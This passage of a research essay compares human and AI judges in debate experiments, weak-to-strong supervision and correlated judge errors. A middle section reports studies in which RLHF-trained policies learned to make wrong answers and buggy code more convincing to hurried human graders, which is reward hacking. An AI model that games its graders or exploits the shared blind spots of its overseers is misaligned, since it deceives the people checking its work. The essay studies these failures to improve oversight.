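The consultancy group's initial accuracy was ten points higher, which makes comparing the two changes a little unfair to consultancy, so it helps to separate the people who began right from those who began wrong. Debate moved people mainly towards the true statement, while consultancy moved them about equally in both directions. Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 19 switched to the true statement, and only 4 of the 38 who were right switched away from it. With a consultant, 16 of the 39 who were wrong switched to the true statement, and 18 of the 41 who were right switched away from it.

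The size of the benefit is less certain. With only 92 people, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, and about half of the gain only brought them up to 50%. But another 232 people also read debates before discussing them with other judges. With them included, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% across 324 people. This ten-point gain is smaller, but the final accuracy is clearly above chance.

### Models that already knew most of the answers

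Among the models that judged without assigned beliefs, debate significantly helped only GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with debate, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

These models started at 85% or higher. A judge that is right so often has few mistakes to correct and many right answers to lose, so its overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well it responds to a debate. The last two columns of this table, worked out from the numbers of changed verdicts that Carro and colleagues report, allow for the different starting points:

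| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (all 324) | 48.5% | 58.6% | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 18% | 10% |

Four of the five models corrected their mistakes about as often as people did, or more often, and all five were less likely to abandon a right answer. People kept 84% of their right answers and corrected 35% of their wrong ones. At those rates, if they had started at 85% accuracy, they would have fallen to 0.85 × 0.84 + 0.15 × 0.35 ≈ 77%. If GPT-4o had started at 48.5%, its accuracy would have risen to about 61%.

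This calculation is rough because each model was wrong in only 14 to 30 of its judgments before the debate, and most questions appear twice, once with the arguments in each order. People who knew enough to start at 85% accuracy would also be harder to persuade away from a right answer. Still, much of the contrast in the paper's title could come from how accurate the judges were before the debate. Claude Sonnet 4, which corrected only 5 of its 28 mistakes, fits the title best.

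Carro and colleagues offer a related explanation. They think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and most of these facts were probably in the models' training data.

Three small open models started with lower accuracy and became less accurate after the debate. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5 7B from 68.2% to 58.6% and Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, though only Gemma's drop was statistically significant. Argument order had a large effect. Gemma picked the true statement 67.7% of the time when the argument for it came first and 27.3% when that argument came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Claude Sonnet 4, tested with assigned beliefs, showed no such effect.

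Of all the AI judges, these three were the weakest relative to the debaters, so by that measure they most resembled an overseer of superhuman work. But many of their errors came from favouring whichever argument they read first. Researchers can measure and correct this systematic error by swapping the order of the arguments, and it has little to do with the difficulty of supersonic aircraft as a subject.

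### Giving a model a mistaken belief

To make the starting points more equal, Carro and colleagues told half of the AI judges to hold the true general belief and half to hold the false one. They asked each judge to answer sincerely from that perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. This lowered the models' average starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. GPT-4o then improved from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, which is close to the gain for people. The other three models' accuracy changed by less than two percentage points.

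The averages hide large differences between judges with true and false beliefs:

| Judge | True general belief: before, after | False general belief: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| People (the 92 who only read a debate) | 61.7%, 70.2% | 20.0%, 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0%, 100% | 3.5%, 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9%, 94.9% | 17.7%, 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0%, 100% | 6.1%, 7.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4%, 99.5% | 16.7%, 5.6% |
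| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4%, 93.4% | 13.1%, 8.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and people both averaged 50%, but this doesn't show that they were equally unable to judge. Gemini's average combines one set of judges that was nearly always right with another that was nearly always wrong. People's results were less extreme, and people were much less confident, averaging 58 before the debate, compared with 82 to 96 for the models.

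Assigning a model a false belief also doesn't make it ignorant in the way a non-expert is. A model told that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft was still trained on text about Concorde, while a person who has never heard of Concorde has no such knowledge to fall back on. If the model changes its verdict after the debate, the argument may have persuaded it, or it may have dropped the role. If it keeps the false verdict, it may be following instructions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions conflict and that this may account for some of the results.

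The researchers also tried to change the three open models' beliefs with persona capping, which keeps a model's internal activity close to the pattern it shows when playing a chosen character. The character could be an astronomer, who would probably hold true beliefs about these topics, or someone afraid of flying, who might hold false ones. Persona capping alone was weak, with judges' answers matching the intended belief 58% of the time, compared with 76% when the researchers only stated the belief in the prompt and 79% when they combined these methods and also described a character in the prompt. Debate didn't significantly improve any of the three models under any method. With all the methods combined, Qwen judges with false beliefs fell from 30.7% to 4.1%.

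Assigned beliefs made the models' confidence misleading too. When Carro and colleagues kept only human verdicts with confidence of at least 75, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. But in panels of Claude judges, agreeing with the assigned belief added about 10 points to a judge's confidence, while being right added only 3.5. Judges with false beliefs were therefore less confident when they were right. A developer's plan to send low-confidence verdicts to an expert would look useless in an experiment with these AI judges, although it might work well with people.

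A model trained without any text about the ten topics would be a fairer match for the human judges, because it would lack the facts without having to pretend. Even then, the comparison would be about missing knowledge, not an inability to follow the argument. A debater can supply missing knowledge, for example by mentioning that Concorde carried passengers from 1976.

### People with a few minutes to check

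In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained policies on substitutes for human judgment and then measured how well people could judge the policies' outputs.

In their reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story and argued for its choice. One version was trained with a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments, and another with a reward model built from general chat preferences. People then had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the story. Training barely improved the policy's accuracy, but it made the wrong answers more convincing. People accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after training with the imitated verdicts, up from 41.0%, and 70.2% after training with the chat preferences, up from 46.7%.

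For programming, the researchers first watched people check code. People typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the training grader accepted any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. Its verdicts correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person and another. Verdicts from the full set of tests, which defined the right answer, correlated less well with people's (0.49).

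After training against this grader, the policy's wrong programs also fooled people more often. With ten minutes per program, computer science and electronics students accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6% before training, even though they spent slightly longer on each one and wrote slightly more tests. Some wrong programs passed all three to five tests a student had written, though the policy had never seen those tests. The wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on their tests.

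This is good evidence that a weakened grader can fail much as hurried people do. But Wen and colleagues designed the grader around people's habits and then checked the resemblance. A researcher who only swaps in a smaller model or turns off a model's reasoning has no comparable reason to expect the grader to fail as people do.

The reading experiment has serious problems, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The reward models never received the story, and the policy received only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The policy could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it learned to make its answers convincing. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team regarded the limited information as part of the design, but the original paper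 doesn't mention it.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the chat-preference reward model, but used a newer Llama model, prompted it to reason and supplied the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the policy learned little but the reward hacking did not return, so the missing text can't fully explain it. They tested only this setting and didn't repeat the human study.

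The reading results therefore provide little evidence about ordinary training on human feedback. They are more relevant to weakened graders, because a policy trained under a grader that couldn't see the story learned arguments that also fooled people who could see it. The programming results seem somewhat more reliable. However, the training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, and the token limit may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

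### Copying a supervisor's mistakes

In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, a strong model (the student) learned directly from a weak model's labels (the supervisor's), without a reward. Their measure compares the student with the same strong model trained on correct labels, which they call the ceiling:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied all of the supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% of the gap with an extra training term that encouraged confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor.

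The students copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. They often agreed with the supervisor at a higher rate than it was right, which is possible only if they shared some of its errors. When the gap in ability was large, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping each run at its best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but finding that point requires the correct labels.

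Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when people supervise superhuman models. Language models are trained on vast amounts of human writing, so they become very good at predicting what people will think and say. They get no such practice in predicting a small model's errors. For example, a large model's training data contains many accounts of people trusting a confident expert who was wrong, but probably very little about why a particular 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepts a lone symbol as an answer. A superhuman model trained on human labels might therefore find it easy to give the answer a person would give, including any mistakes. If so, experiments with small supervisors understate the problem.

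Later studies suggest that results from one weak AI supervisor may not carry over to another, let alone to a person. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that strong models overfit to a weak supervisor's wrong labels, and that simply filtering out those labels lowers the quality of the remaining questions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), some strong models ended up worse than their supervisors when the new data differed from the training data. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives which of a supervisor's errors hold the strong model back, and finds that this depends on how the two models represent the task.

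All three studies used models as supervisors, so they don't test the warning about human errors. A direct test would train one copy of a strong model on labels from people and another on labels from an equally accurate small model, then count how many of the labeling mistakes each copy learned.

### Mistakes that models have in common

A small model would be a better stand-in for a person if the two tended to make the same mistakes. There is more evidence that models share mistakes with one another than with people.

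A measure of how much two models' errors overlap must allow for chance. If two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. If the observed figure is 84%, their overlap beyond chance is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues refined this measure so that two models count as disagreeing when they choose different wrong answers. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

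Models' errors also overlap on open-ended estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not the same questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

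Rao and Callison-Burch tested three language models on 92 medical items where one automatic judge had disagreed with the human label. The models repeated the judge's verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected by chance. So the models tended to agree with one another against the human label, although some of those labels may be wrong.

If a policy and its AI judge share a misconception, the judge will approve the resulting mistake, while a person without that misconception might object. A person may also fall for something that no model would. An experiment with an AI judge could therefore exaggerate some dangers of human oversight and miss others.

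The evidence on weak supervisors doesn't settle whether a person would supervise a strong model better than a small model would. Goel and colleagues trained students on weak labels across 15 tasks and found that a student gained more when its mistakes differed from the supervisor's (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy). A person probably differs from a strong model more than a small model does, so this result suggests the person should be the more useful supervisor. But Burns and colleagues warn that a strong model may find a person's mistakes easier to copy, which would make the person less useful.

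Some evidence suggests that models become more like people as they improve. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that newer and larger models are generally better substitutes for human judges, though how well they substitute varies greatly between datasets. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research in which image classifiers trained on more data made more humanlike mistakes. If the same is true of judges, using a smaller model to imitate a non-expert could make the judge less like a person.

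Panels of judges show the practical effect of shared mistakes. When Carro and colleagues grouped people in threes, debate raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 43.1% to 62.5%. With votes weighted by confidence, it reached 65.3%. Panels of Claude judges with assigned beliefs didn't improve significantly after debate, and the difference between seven judges and three (56.3% and 53.8%) could be due to chance. Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed different models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different assigned personalities, so the mix of models may not explain the whole gain.

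### When the judge really will be a model

Kenton and colleagues defended their debate experiments by arguing that if earlier models will grade later ones, a weak AI judge is the real case and not a stand-in for a human one. Goel and colleagues write that developers already use language models to label training data and score outputs because human labels are slow and expensive. They expect people to rely on AI judges even more as models' mistakes become harder to find.

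For this kind of oversight, it doesn't matter whether the judge errs like a person. The experiment should reproduce the mistakes that the judge shares with the model it grades, because they are part of the danger. Goel and colleagues give an example of how such mistakes could mislead a developer. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge, working without an answer key, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. A developer who relied on this judge would have picked the smaller Qwen model, even though it scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

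The reply doesn't cover the judge that Kenton and colleagues stopped from reasoning, or judges that no developer would use, such as one that must believe supersonic flight is impossible or one so small that the order of the arguments sways it. Experiments with those judges still need some other reason to think that their errors resemble a real overseer's.

People would still have to audit the earlier model's verdicts, because comparing them with the later model's won't reveal mistakes that both models make. Talking to AI judges may not help the auditors much. Carro and colleagues had people discuss a debate with two models, one arguing for each statement. The people's accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance, while their average confidence rose from 71 to 76.
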